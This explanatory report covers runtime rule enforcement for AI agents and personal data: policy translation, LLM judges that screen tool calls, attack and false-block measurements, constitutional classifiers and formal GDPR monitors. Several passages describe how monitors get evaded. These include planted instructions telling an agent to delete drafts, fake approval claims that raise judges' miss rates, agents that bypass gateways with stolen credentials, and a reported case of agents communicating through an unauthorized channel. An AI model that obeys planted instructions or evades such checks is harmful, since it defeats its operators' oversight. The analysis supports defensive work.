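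Much of AWS's advice is about the document rather than the code. AWS recommends replacing "recently" with a number of minutes, replacing a "reasonable" transfer amount with, for instance, one below $10,000, and stating whether a limit of three transfers an hour applies to the caller or to the account. The advice is sound, but following it means making policy decisions. A bank may have written "reasonable" because its managers could not agree on a number, or because they wanted staff to consider the customer. Whoever prepares the document for translation into code now has to choose the number, and may not have the authority to do so.

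### How often models write the wrong rule

AWS's scientists say that checking the model's output with Cedar Analysis and returning the errors to the model significantly improves accuracy, but they give no figures. *AgentSpec* (2025), which presents a rule language for AI agents, provides some independent evidence. Each rule has a trigger (such as a financial transaction), a condition (such as an amount above a threshold) and a response (such as asking the user to confirm).

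The researchers tested their rules on agents that write code, agents that control robots, and self-driving cars. The rules prevented more than 90 percent of the unsafe code executions and all of the hazardous robot actions, and the cars complied with traffic laws in every case. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the robots, o1's rules had a precision of about 96 percent and a recall of about 71 percent, so they would catch about 71 of every 100 dangerous actions and raise about three false alarms. In the other two tests, o1's rules identified 87 percent of the risky code and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios.

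The model-written rules mostly failed by permitting too much. This kind of error is dangerous because users complain about needless refusals but may never notice a missing rule. The numbers probably understate what current models can do, since o1 dates from 2024. They also don't apply directly to AWS's product, where the model starts from a company's written rules and gets error messages back, and the gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. Because of that default, a forgotten `permit` causes a needless refusal, though a bad action can still get through if the model omits a `forbid`.

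Enforcing a rule that has already been written can work much better. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which applies rules about the order of actions while the model is writing its request and steers it to a request that complies. In tests on retail customer service and airline bookings, Agent-C raised compliance from 77 to 100 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84 to 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more of their tasks. The 100 percent figure measures compliance with the rules Agent-C received, so a mistake in those rules would not have lowered it.

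Greenlight, which AWS announced on 1 December 2026 and offers as a preview, tries to catch such mistakes before they take effect. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to flag conflicts between rules and to find ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. The company's staff approve the rules, and the gateway enforces them.

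AWS says automated reasoning can prove or disprove statements with 100 percent certainty, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). Greenlight searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, which seems to recover some of the analysis that Dogwood gave up. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson considers this a real advance but adds that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, not that it is right.

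Before accepting a change, staff can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block, which helps them check whether the rulebook is right. This is close to Schneider's advice to run a specification on examples and look for surprises. If the examples included the four transfers, a reviewer would see the $1,000 transfer refused and could ask whether the bank wanted that.

Greenlight can also propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity. This is convenient, but an agent's past actions are weak evidence of what a company wants. If the agent has issued hundreds of unjustified refunds and nobody complained, a model could propose a rule that permits them. Staff have to approve each proposal, but AWS's scientists warn elsewhere that people grow tired of constantly approving an agent's actions. Staff could also tire of approving a steady stream of proposed rules, and a bad rule does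 more lasting damage than a single bad action.

### Requests that bypass the gateway

AgentCore's guarantee covers only tool requests that go through the gateway. An agent with another route to the same database, such as a password in a file it can read, can bypass the gateway. Conditions on history also do not cover requests between gateways and agents in different AWS accounts or regions. They require any company software that a request passes through to forward a token linking the request to the session.

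AWS has started to cover actions that do not pass through the gateway. In the autumn of 2026 it introduced Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that applies Dogwood rules to agents that read files and run commands on a computer. Greenlight can send its rules to the gateway or to Strands Box. But Dickson points out that Greenlight's access check covers only the gateway and agent environment that the customer names, so it does not establish that the agent cannot reach another gateway.

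Customers therefore have to check the other routes themselves, even when an agent is supposed to be isolated. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that such agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel.

The gateway also depends on what the tools report. The bank permits a transfer after the identity tool returns "verified". If an impostor fools that tool, the gateway will apply the rule correctly and let the impostor move the money. Dickson gives a similar example, and adds that a rule written for one spelling of a value will not cover the same value spelled differently.

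Microsoft's Agent Control Specification separates checkpoints from rules more sharply than AWS does. It fixes the points at which software must check an agent's actions and leaves the content of the rules to others. A common set of checkpoints could let a company change its rules, or its supplier of rules, without rebuilding its agents, but it cannot help the bank decide whether a refused transfer counts. AWS helps more with such questions because its translator has to produce an answer, but this also makes it easier for a bank to adopt that answer without noticing that a choice was made.

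### Rules without their reasons

In AWS's example, the bank's compliance team wrote the rules for human staff. A clerk who found the cap unclear could ask a colleague, or could see that a refused transfer had moved no money and let the $1,000 go through, but the gateway does neither.

A company needs little justification for restricting its own agent, just as an employer can tell a clerk not to issue large refunds. Restrictions that affect other people are harder to justify. The transfer tool in AWS's example moves funds between a customer's own accounts, so a refusal stops customers from moving their own money, and they had no say in how the bank counts attempts. The bank could ease the restriction by letting a supervisor approve transfers above the cap, as it already does for refunds above $500.

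Many rules also come from outside the company. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, plans to use Greenlight to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. A legal requirement and an investor's preference can produce identical code, although a lender may negotiate only the preference. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst whom CBINEWS quotes, says that the security, legal, communications and finance departments all need a say before there is a policy to turn into code. Dickson adds that at most companies, part of the policy is known only to a few long-serving employees or consists of exceptions that nobody wrote down.

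AWS advises companies to cut rationale, background and commentary from a document before submitting it, because the software translates rules and does not summarise. That probably makes the code more accurate, but it removes what a reviewer would need to decide whether refused transfers should count toward the $50,000 cap. If the bank set the cap to limit its losses from fraud, counting them makes some sense, since a run of large refused transfers suggests something is wrong. If it wanted only to limit how much money moves in half a day, a refused transfer does not add to the total. A company that follows AWS's advice should at least keep the full original document with the generated code, so that reviewers can see the reasons for each rule.

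## Plain-language rules judged by a model

A language model could try to directly apply some of the rules that AWS's translator sets aside. Google Cloud offers software in which an administrator writes a rule in ordinary English, and a second language model, the judge, checks each tool call an agent proposes against the rule and allows or denies the call. Nobody has to turn the rule into code. But the judge makes mistakes, so a company that relies on it needs to know how many violations it lets through and how much legitimate work it stops.

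Google calls these rules semantic governance policies. They were in preview in November 2026, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### What the judge sees

When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and looks up the rules for that agent. According to Google Cloud, the gateway then sends the judge the rules, the proposed call, the user's request, the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools. The judge returns "allow" or "deny" with a short written reason. If the judge denies the call, the call does not run, and the agent receives a message explaining the refusal.

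A call has to comply with the company's rules and fit what the user asked for. If a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the judge should deny the email even if no company rule mentions it. This intent check protects against planted instructions. It also makes each user's request part of the specification, unless the company switches the check off.

Google's main example is a finance team's agent that can search files, send emails and delete drafts. The agent's one rule is that quarterly results must stay inside the company until the earnings release. The judge allows an email of the results to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

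An exact rule could check the investor's address, but it would be hard to write one that recognises the earnings results, which the agent might attach as a spreadsheet or mention in half a sentence. A language model is useful for this, but it does not look facts up when it judges. Google tells administrators to put the earnings date in the agent's instructions, and if the company moves the release and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the old date.

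### Who settles what the rule means

AWS's translation produces code that a person can read before it takes effect. With a judge, an ambiguity stays in the rule until a call forces the judge to interpret it. If a customer asked to move the last $1,000 under the bank's $50,000 cap, the judge would have to decide whether an earlier refused transfer counts toward the cap. The bank would learn of the decision from the log, and the judge might decide differently the next day. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts "may vary" because language models are probabilistic. Replacing the judge with a newer model could also change how the rule is applied, even if the bank didn't edit it.

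Administrators still have to adapt their writing to the software. Like AWS, Google Cloud warns against vague words. It also recommends using the tools' own parameter names and writing "disallow" rather than "try to avoid", because phrasing affects the judge. Following this advice tends to produce rules such as "accept refunds only where the amount is $80 or less", which an exact gate could enforce without error. Ray recommends exact gates for such rules and a judge only for rules that depend on meaning. That seems right, since using a judge to compare two numbers adds errors and cost. In a sample log from Google, checking one refund took 1,859 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for.

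In another of Google's examples, the judge enforces something weaker than the rule. A marketing agent may not start a campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The judge denies the first attempt because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign. Google presents this as correct, but the only evidence of approval is the user's statement. The refund rule in AWS's bank example required a recorded approval for the same charge. A company could come closer to that standard by having the agent fetch the approval from a system the user cannot edit.

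The judge checks only proposed tool calls, so it won't stop the agent from typing the quarterly results into a chat reply. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a call whose response is streamed word by word produces an error or no verdict, and a call to a model provider that the administrator forgot to include produces no verdict.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of rule-breaking calls that it allows, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate calls that it blocks. If an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 100 break a rule, a judge with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-block rate of 5 percent allows 10 rule-breaking calls and blocks 495 legitimate ones.

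| | Breaks a rule | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Blocked | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 85 percent of the judge's blocks are mistakes, even though it is right about at least 90 percent of violations and at least 90 percent of legitimate calls, because legitimate calls are much more common. Staff who review the denials would find one real violation in every six or seven, and might start to skim them as Citigroup's traders skimmed their warnings. The false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for even half the blocks to be correct.

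Misses add up over a long task. Let $\beta$ be the miss rate, $q$ the chance that any given call breaks a rule, and $H$ the number of calls. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H.$$

With $q = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.1$ and 20 calls, this is about 2 percent. If an attacker has taken over the agent and every call is a violation, it is about 88 percent.

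Google's documentation gives neither rate for its judge. Google plans to test the product on AgentDojo, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026). AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to misdirect them. Ray's July 2026 paper tested other judges on the same benchmark.

### The best trade-off from given information

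Ray's judges give each item a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break a rule, and the gate blocks everything at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. A made-up judge with only three scores shows why there is a limit to how good this trade-off can be.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
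| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring calls misses 40 percent of violations and blocks 5 percent of legitimate calls. Blocking medium-scoring calls too cuts the miss rate to 10 percent but raises the false-block rate to 20 percent. No gate that relies on this score alone can achieve a 10 percent miss rate with fewer false blocks. High scores are 12 times as common among violations as among legitimate calls, medium scores twice as common, and low scores an eighth as common, so blocking calls in that order catches the most violations for each legitimate call blocked.

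In general, let $I$ be whatever information the gate has before the action. The best trade-off is

$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = \min\big\{\, P(\text{block} \mid \text{legitimate}) \;:\; P(\text{allow} \mid \text{violation}) \le \beta \,\big\},$$

where the minimum covers every rule that uses only $I$, including rules that sometimes choose at random. Ray gets this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. The best rule blocks cases in order of how much more likely the information is under a violation than under a legitimate call. Combining several judges can improve on one judge's score, but no combination can beat the limit set by the information they all share.

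Giving a judge more information can lower the limit but never raise it, although a particular judge may fail to use the information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same proposed call and the same text, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked about 97 percent of the pairs correctly (counting ties as half), compared with 56 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Google's intent check depends on this distinction, so its accuracy probably varies a lot with the choice of judge.

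The larger comparison covered 23 judges, including open models, commercial ones and a dedicated safety classifier. Each scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 legitimate user tasks and 35 goals of planted instructions. Ray measured how often a judge would score a random violation above a random legitimate task, where 50 percent is guessing. The judges ranged from 66 to 86 percent. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model that Ray had chosen beforehand as the reference, reached 81 percent. No judge did significantly better, and only Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse, on one of two statistical tests. Larger models did not consistently do better. With so few instructions, though, the comparison would typically have missed real differences of up to about ten points, so it does not show that the judges are equally good.

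These scores probably understate what a judge like Google's can do. Ray's judges were given only an instruction, without the conversation or the tool call, and some of the planted goals look harmless out of context. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 98 percent. Some of the commercial judges, such as Claude Opus 4.5, are also about a year old.

### A certificate that blocking everything can satisfy

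A company can choose the threshold by trial and error, or it can use conformal calibration, which comes with a guarantee. Suppose the company collects 99 known violations, has the judge score them, and wants to miss at most 10 percent of future violations. It sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores and blocks anything that scores at or above it.

The gate misses a new violation only if its score falls below the threshold. Counting the new one, there are 100 violations, and if the new one is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, the chance that it is among the lowest ten is 10 percent. The argument doesn't require the judge to be good, or the scores to follow any particular distribution. For $n$ known violations, tasks of $H$ calls, and a target $\delta$ for the chance that a task contains a missed violation, Ray sets the threshold at the score in position

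$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

from the bottom. If $k = 0$, the gate blocks everything.

The certificate limits only misses, so a gate can satisfy it by blocking every call, and this happens in practice. With a 5 percent target, $k$ is zero unless the company has at least 19 known violations for single calls, or 399 for tasks of 20 calls. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division by $H$, but then the company needs a collection of comparable whole tasks. Ray calibrated on half of the 35 AgentDojo violations at a time, and at the 5 percent target all 23 judges blocked everything.

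At a 10 percent target, Gemma missed about 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate tasks. In the example of 10,000 calls, that rate would block about 7,700 legitimate ones. At a 20 percent target, it missed about 14 percent of the violations, but the upper end of the margin of error was 26 percent, so the test could not confirm that the judge met the target. On the 60 labelled tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter judge missed about 6 percent of the violations and blocked only 3 percent of the legitimate calls at the 10 percent target. A judge can therefore earn the same certificate whether it blocks very little legitimate work or most of it, so a buyer also needs to ask for the false-block rate.

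The assumption about the ranking, called exchangeability, is that future violations resemble the collected ones closely enough that swapping them would not change the probabilities. A new kind of fraud can break it, and so can an attacker who tries to make violations look innocent. Ray added a short false claim of prior approval to all 35 violations and left the threshold at 50. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested, and Gemma's rose from 23 to 80 percent. The changes for the other three judges, including two Claude models whose miss rates fell, could have been chance. In Google's marketing example, the user's message about the vice-president is the same type of claim as the one Ray added.

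If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\bar\eta$ on each call, the certified risk rises from $\delta$ to as much as $\delta + H\bar\eta$. A company could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it knew $\bar\eta$. The guarantee requires an upper bound on $\bar\eta$, and testing a few attacks gives only a lower bound. How to establish an upper bound for changes of wording is an open problem.

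### When a block changes the next proposal

The results so far are for calls judged separately. An agent that receives a refusal usually tries something else, such as correcting its mistake or finding another way to do the same forbidden thing, though it might also give up. Google's gateway can tell the agent why the judge denied the call. The explanation should help an agent correct an honest mistake, but it could also help a hijacked agent find a version of the call that passes.

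Ray proves with a small example that records of an agent running without a gate cannot show how well a gate will work. Two agents each make two proposals. The first proposal breaks a rule with probability $q$, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the gate allows the first proposal, both agents make a harmless second one. If the gate blocks it, agent A's second proposal is still harmless, but agent B's breaks a rule with probability $p$.

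A gate that must let nothing bad through has to block the first proposal from either agent. It can then allow A's second proposal but must block B's. The expected number of legitimate proposals it blocks is $1-q$ for A and $(1-q)+(1-p)$ for B, or 0.9 and 1.4 when $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$. Without a gate, the two agents behave identically, so the company cannot tell from ungated records which one it has.

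Google Cloud offers a dry run mode for testing rules before enforcement. Like AWS's log-only mode, it blocks nothing, so a company cannot use it to learn what the agent does after a refusal. That would need a further trial with blocking switched on, preferably in a test environment.

Ray ran such a trial on AgentDojo. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model, and each condition covered 949 runs with planted instructions.

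| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, largely because it blocked most calls. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but this gate still cut completed tasks from 26 to 16 percent. The reduction in attacks with the larger judge was not statistically significant. Because the thresholds differed, the table does not show that smaller judges are safer. Gemma, the reference judge in the earlier comparison, did not help much in the loop either. On the banking tasks, it blocked 35 percent of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

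Ray then repeated 389 of the runs and compared each with and without a gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to refusals that steered the agent onto a different path. Some may be variation between runs, since 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent in the first round and 38 in the repeat. The proof doesn't depend on these counts, but they suggest that a gate could reduce successful attacks by much less than the number of bad calls it blocks.

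A gate can do better if it takes its own earlier refusals into account. In a two-step model that Ray solved exactly, with the risk held to 5 percent, the best gate with a full memory blocked 0.55 legitimate proposals on average, compared with 0.86 for the best gate using only the current score and step, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold. To calculate this, Ray had to specify how the agent would respond to a refusal, which a company rarely knows about its own agent.

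### A constitution turned into training data

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers to enforce plain-language rules. The rules, called a constitution, list kinds of content a model may and may not produce. For instance, they allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

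Google's judge is given the rule at every call, whereas these classifiers learn the constitution only from training examples. Changing a rule therefore requires new examples and more training. But the developer can measure both missed violations and false blocks before release, and can reduce false blocks by adding harmless examples that resemble violations.

The first version cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the refusal rate on real traffic to 0.05 percent. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, so this is roughly the rate of false blocks. At that rate, the judge in the earlier example would wrongly block about 5 calls instead of 495.

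The new version also uses about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that processes every exchange in full. A check that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that needs more, so a false alarm at the first stage leads to extra computation instead of a refusal. Part of the system uses the model's internal activity as well as its text. In Ray's terms, this is extra information, which can lower the whole trade-off curve.

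A company can't expect the same numbers for its own rules. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content, whereas whether a request breaks a rule about quarterly results depends on who is asking and the date. Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. It caught 85 percent of the violations among the 60 labelled tool calls but 54 percent of those from AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10 percent on both.

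The two routes also differ in who writes the rules. Google's customers write their own and can change them quickly. Anthropic writes the constitution for everyone who uses the protected models, including people whose harmless questions fall in the 0.05 percent. It justifies this by arguing that a chemical weapon would harm people outside the conversation, so neither the user nor the company that deploys the model could waive the rule on their behalf. That argument supports having a rule, but Anthropic still decides what the rule covers.

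## Data protection law as a specification

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Since 2018 it has required organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, to use information about a person. It also gives people rights to see, correct and delete what an organisation holds about them. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted it, whereas the authority of Anthropic's constitution rests on a company's judgement. The GDPR is written for people to interpret, so an enforcement layer needs a version that software can apply.

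*Enforcing the GDPR*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, reports that regulators imposed nearly €3 billion in GDPR fines between July 2018 and May 2023, but that violations are still widespread. Their research group at ETH Zürich is trying to prevent violations by translating parts of the law into formulas that a monitor can enforce. The translation involves many small legal decisions, and so far computer scientists have made most of them.

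### From legal terms to logged events

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) sets out the method. A program reports its actions as events to an enforcer, which logs each one with its time. If a website uses Alice's birthday to choose advertisements, the log might contain `uses("website.com", "birthday", "Alice", "advertisement")`. An ontology, which lists the possible events and their meanings, links the law's terms to what the program does. The policy is a formula that describes every log the law allows.

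Engineers also have to state what the enforcer can do about each event. It can prevent a suppressible event and bring about a causable one, but it can only record an event that is merely observable. Using data is suppressible if the program asks permission before each use. Deleting data is causable if the program has a delete function that the enforcer can call. Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* that consent must be only observable, because otherwise an enforcer could satisfy "no use without consent" by writing a false consent into the log.

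A policy is enforceable if some enforcer can keep the system compliant with it at all times. It is transparently enforceable if some enforcer can do this while suppressing or causing events only when the system would otherwise violate the policy. Both properties depend on the engineers' list of what the enforcer can do. The consent rule is transparently enforceable if the enforcer can suppress the use of data, but an enforcer that can only observe events cannot enforce it. No algorithm can decide enforceability for every formula, so the group's tools check whether a formula belongs to a class known to be enforceable.

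### Consent that a person can withdraw

The formulas are in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular people and data, to the order of events, and to the time between them. The 2024 paper's introductory example requires only that the person consented at some earlier time. Under that rule, a website could go on using Alice's birthday after she had withdrawn her consent, which the GDPR allows her to do at any time. Basin and colleagues give a version that handles withdrawal:

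$$\Box\,\forall u,d,p.\; \big(\mathrm{Use}(d,p) \wedge \mathrm{PersonalData}(d,u)\big) \rightarrow \big(\neg\mathrm{Revoke}(u,p)\;\,\mathsf{S}\;\,\mathrm{Consent}(u,p)\big)$$

The box means "always" and $\mathsf{S}$ means "since". Whenever the system uses data $d$ about user $u$ for purpose $p$, $u$ must have consented to $p$ and not revoked that consent since. If Alice consents to advertising on Monday and revokes it on Wednesday, the enforcer allows the website to use her birthday for advertising on Tuesday and suppresses the same use on Thursday.

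The consent event in this formula includes a person and a purpose but no item of data, so Alice's consent to advertising covers both her birthday and her email address. The group's 2023 system recorded consent separately for each item. The researchers chose between these versions themselves, because the GDPR requires consent to be "specific" without settling which version is right.

The GDPR covers any operation on personal data, including storage, but the 2023 system treats data as used, and so checks it, only when it influences the program's output. Hublet and colleagues argue that this excludes nothing a monitor could enforce, because data that never affects an output is data the company did not need, and a monitor cannot enforce the rule against collecting unnecessary data. They may be right, but a company could still hoard data without the enforcer stopping it.

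An earlier formalisation by Arfelt and co-authors did not tie each item of data to the person it came from, so Bob's consent could have justified using Alice's data. The 2023 version fixed this.

### Deletion within 2,592,000 seconds

A company can break the rule on deletion by doing nothing, so a gate that only refuses actions cannot enforce it. Basin and colleagues write the rule as

$$\Box\,\forall u.\; \mathrm{DeleteRequest}(u) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,\,2592000]}\,\forall d.\,\big(\mathrm{PersonalData}(d,u) \rightarrow \mathrm{Delete}(d)\big),$$

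where the diamond means "at some time within the interval" and 2,592,000 is the number of seconds in 30 days. The deadline makes this a safety property, but halting the program would not stop the clock, as with Schneider's rule about waiting times. The enforcer has to delete the data itself if the company has not done so in time.

Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about the request. Hublet and colleagues apply that limit to the erasure itself and convert the month to 30 days. A request that arrives on 1 February is normally due on 1 March, 28 days later, so an enforcer that waited the full 30 days would be late.

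The 2023 paper offers two readings of "without undue delay". A "zealous" enforcer deletes the data at once, and a "lazy" one waits for up to 30 days. Hublet and colleagues think the zealous reading may be closer to the spirit of the law but leave the choice open. But an enforcer that is transparent with respect to the 30-day formula has to wait until the last moment, in case the company deletes the data itself.

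The formula also leaves out the conditions and exceptions in Article 17. If a customer asked a shop to erase an invoice that tax law requires the shop to keep, the enforcer would delete it. This omission matters more than most because a deleted invoice may be impossible to recover, whereas a use of data that the enforcer wrongly suppresses can go ahead later.

### A formula that lawyers had checked

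The 2024 paper started from DAPRECO, the most comprehensive formal version of the GDPR, by Robaldo and co-authors. The researchers converted its 966 formulas automatically, then reworked by hand the provisions it covers in seven articles. Of these, they describe Article 7(1) in detail because legal experts had helped validate DAPRECO's version of it. When the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) relies on consent, Article 7(1) requires it to be able to show that the person consented.

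DAPRECO's formula imposed this duty only if the consent and the processing happened at the same moment. If Alice consented on Monday and the company used her data on Tuesday, the company did not have to be able to prove her consent. Hublet and colleagues changed "consents" to "has at some time consented". They also replaced the event for processing "based on a purpose" with one for processing based on consent, which is the law's own term. Using WhyEnf, one of their tools, they then confirmed that the revised formula was transparently enforceable. The enforcer suppresses processing whenever the system reports that it cannot demonstrate the consent.

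The corrected formula also seems flawed, because it matches only consent given to the processor, the firm that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If Alice signs up for a shop's newsletter and a mailing company sends it, she has given her consent to the shop, so the formula appears to impose no duty on anyone. WhyEnf could not have detected this, because a formula can be enforceable and still misstate the law.

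Hublet and colleagues think the lawyers missed the original errors because nobody had documented what the events meant, and because the notation for time was too complex even for its specialists. In their method, a program can check only whether the formula is enforceable, so a legal expert must judge whether it is an acceptable interpretation of the law and whether the events match legal definitions. No legal expert took part in the 2024 case study, which they call preliminary.

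### Coverage, speed and mislabelled actions

The 2023 system enforces rules on consent and purpose, and the rights to access, correct, erase, restrict and object. These provisions, together with some articles for which the system provides only a starting point, appear in 66 percent of the violations in a public database of GDPR fines. Hublet and colleagues call this a rough upper bound on what their approach could cover. The approach does not cover security failures, which appear in 22 percent of cases.

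Data minimisation, which limits data to what a purpose requires, appears in 10 percent. A monitor cannot enforce it by watching one run of a program, because whether the program needed a user's birthday, for example, depends on what the program could have done without it. Schneider's monitors could not detect leaks of secrets for a similar reason.

The group tested the system on a microblog, a conference manager and a health-records application. For ordinary pages, enforcement added at most 10 milliseconds to the program's own computation. Basin and colleagues later quote this figure as the overhead, but it excludes the time spent waiting for the enforcer's verdicts, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the system's running time. Total response times stayed below 75 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

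Even with a correct formula and a fast enforcer, enforcement depends on the program reporting the right events. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, cites the 2022 breach at Optus, an Australian telecoms company, in which an attacker took the personal data of about a third of the country's population. Optus had an access check, but because of a coding error, an old interface never invoked it. To enforce consent rules, developers have to make sure that the program reports every relevant database operation as a use of personal data, and that it records consent only when a user gives it. The log cannot show whether clicking "yes" on a confusing banner counts as consent in the legal sense.

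### Vehicles in the park and legitimate interests

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms in law have a core of clear cases and a fringe of unclear ones, a feature he called open texture. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is debatable whether a bicycle or a toy car is one. *How L4 Approaches Law*, part of the documentation for L4, a programming language for legal rules, also raises the questions of where the park ends and whether the rule applies when the park is flooded.

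"Legitimate interest" in the GDPR has the same structure. An organisation may use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh it, particularly if that person is a child. Preventing fraud is a clear case, and the GDPR's preamble mentions it. An employee who looks up a former partner's address in the customer database clearly has no such interest.

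A case about the Dutch tennis association falls between these. The association sold members' details to sponsors, and the Dutch regulator fined it, reasoning that a purely commercial interest could not be legitimate. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that such an interest could be legitimate if it was lawful. It left a national court to decide whether the disclosure was necessary and whether the members' interests outweighed the association's. The guard that could not see Oma's edit to her passport draft needed more information about events, whereas everyone in this case knew what the association had done but disagreed about the law.

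The 2023 system does not judge whether a claimed legal ground is valid, because, as Hublet and colleagues acknowledge, software cannot check this. An application can claim a ground with a single instruction, and the enforcer records the claim and allows the use. A dishonest developer could therefore avoid the consent rule, at least until somebody objected.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies GDPR rules to the tool calls of AI agents. Its monitor, C-Trace, blocks the use of personal data without prior consent unless the company's policy file labels the purpose as a legitimate interest. In the paper's shopping assistant example, customer support has this label but marketing does not. If a user writes that they consented to marketing yesterday, C-Trace still blocks the marketing email because only the shop's consent form can create a consent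 event. Google's judge, by contrast, accepted a user's word that a vice-president had approved a campaign.

If the shop added the label to marketing, C-Trace would allow every marketing email without consent, even though it was working correctly. The policy file also lists the data each purpose needs, so C-Trace can enforce a version of data minimisation. In both cases, the monitor enforces a legal judgement that the company made in advance.

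Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents set up never to refuse a request. It blocked every violation when it could identify all the personal data in a message. When it randomly missed 10 percent of the categories of data, up to 12 percent of some kinds of violation got through. The researchers also gave a language model the text of the GDPR and had it label a sample of the violations independently. Its labels matched their own test in every case about erasure but in only 71 percent of those about consent. They attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel requires consent. Open texture would predict disagreement in such cases, though a language model is a weak substitute for a court.

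### Referring unclear cases to a person

Formal rules are still useful despite open texture, because an enforcer can decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. A shop's enforcer could allow fraud checks, block the sale of customers' medical purchases, and refer any new purpose to the shop's data protection officer. This is practical because the officer can usually judge a purpose once, before the software runs, instead of judging each use. The label in C-Trace's policy file would then record the officer's decision. If the balance depends on the individual, as it does for children, the enforcer also needs to detect those cases and refer them.

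It is harder to recognise which cases are unclear. In a 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it is doubtful that the ban on vehicles was meant to exclude it. Software applying a formal rule would treat the truck as a clear case and block it, and nobody would review the decision. The people affected therefore need a way to challenge decisions that the software did not refer for review.

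The GDPR gives people a right to object to the use of their data. The 2023 system enforces this right by blocking all further use of the data once a person objects to the legal ground claimed for using it. This is stricter than the law, which doesn't allow objections to some grounds and sometimes lets an organisation continue if it shows compelling reasons. Under the system's rule, a customer could stop a bank from using data that the bank must check under money-laundering law.

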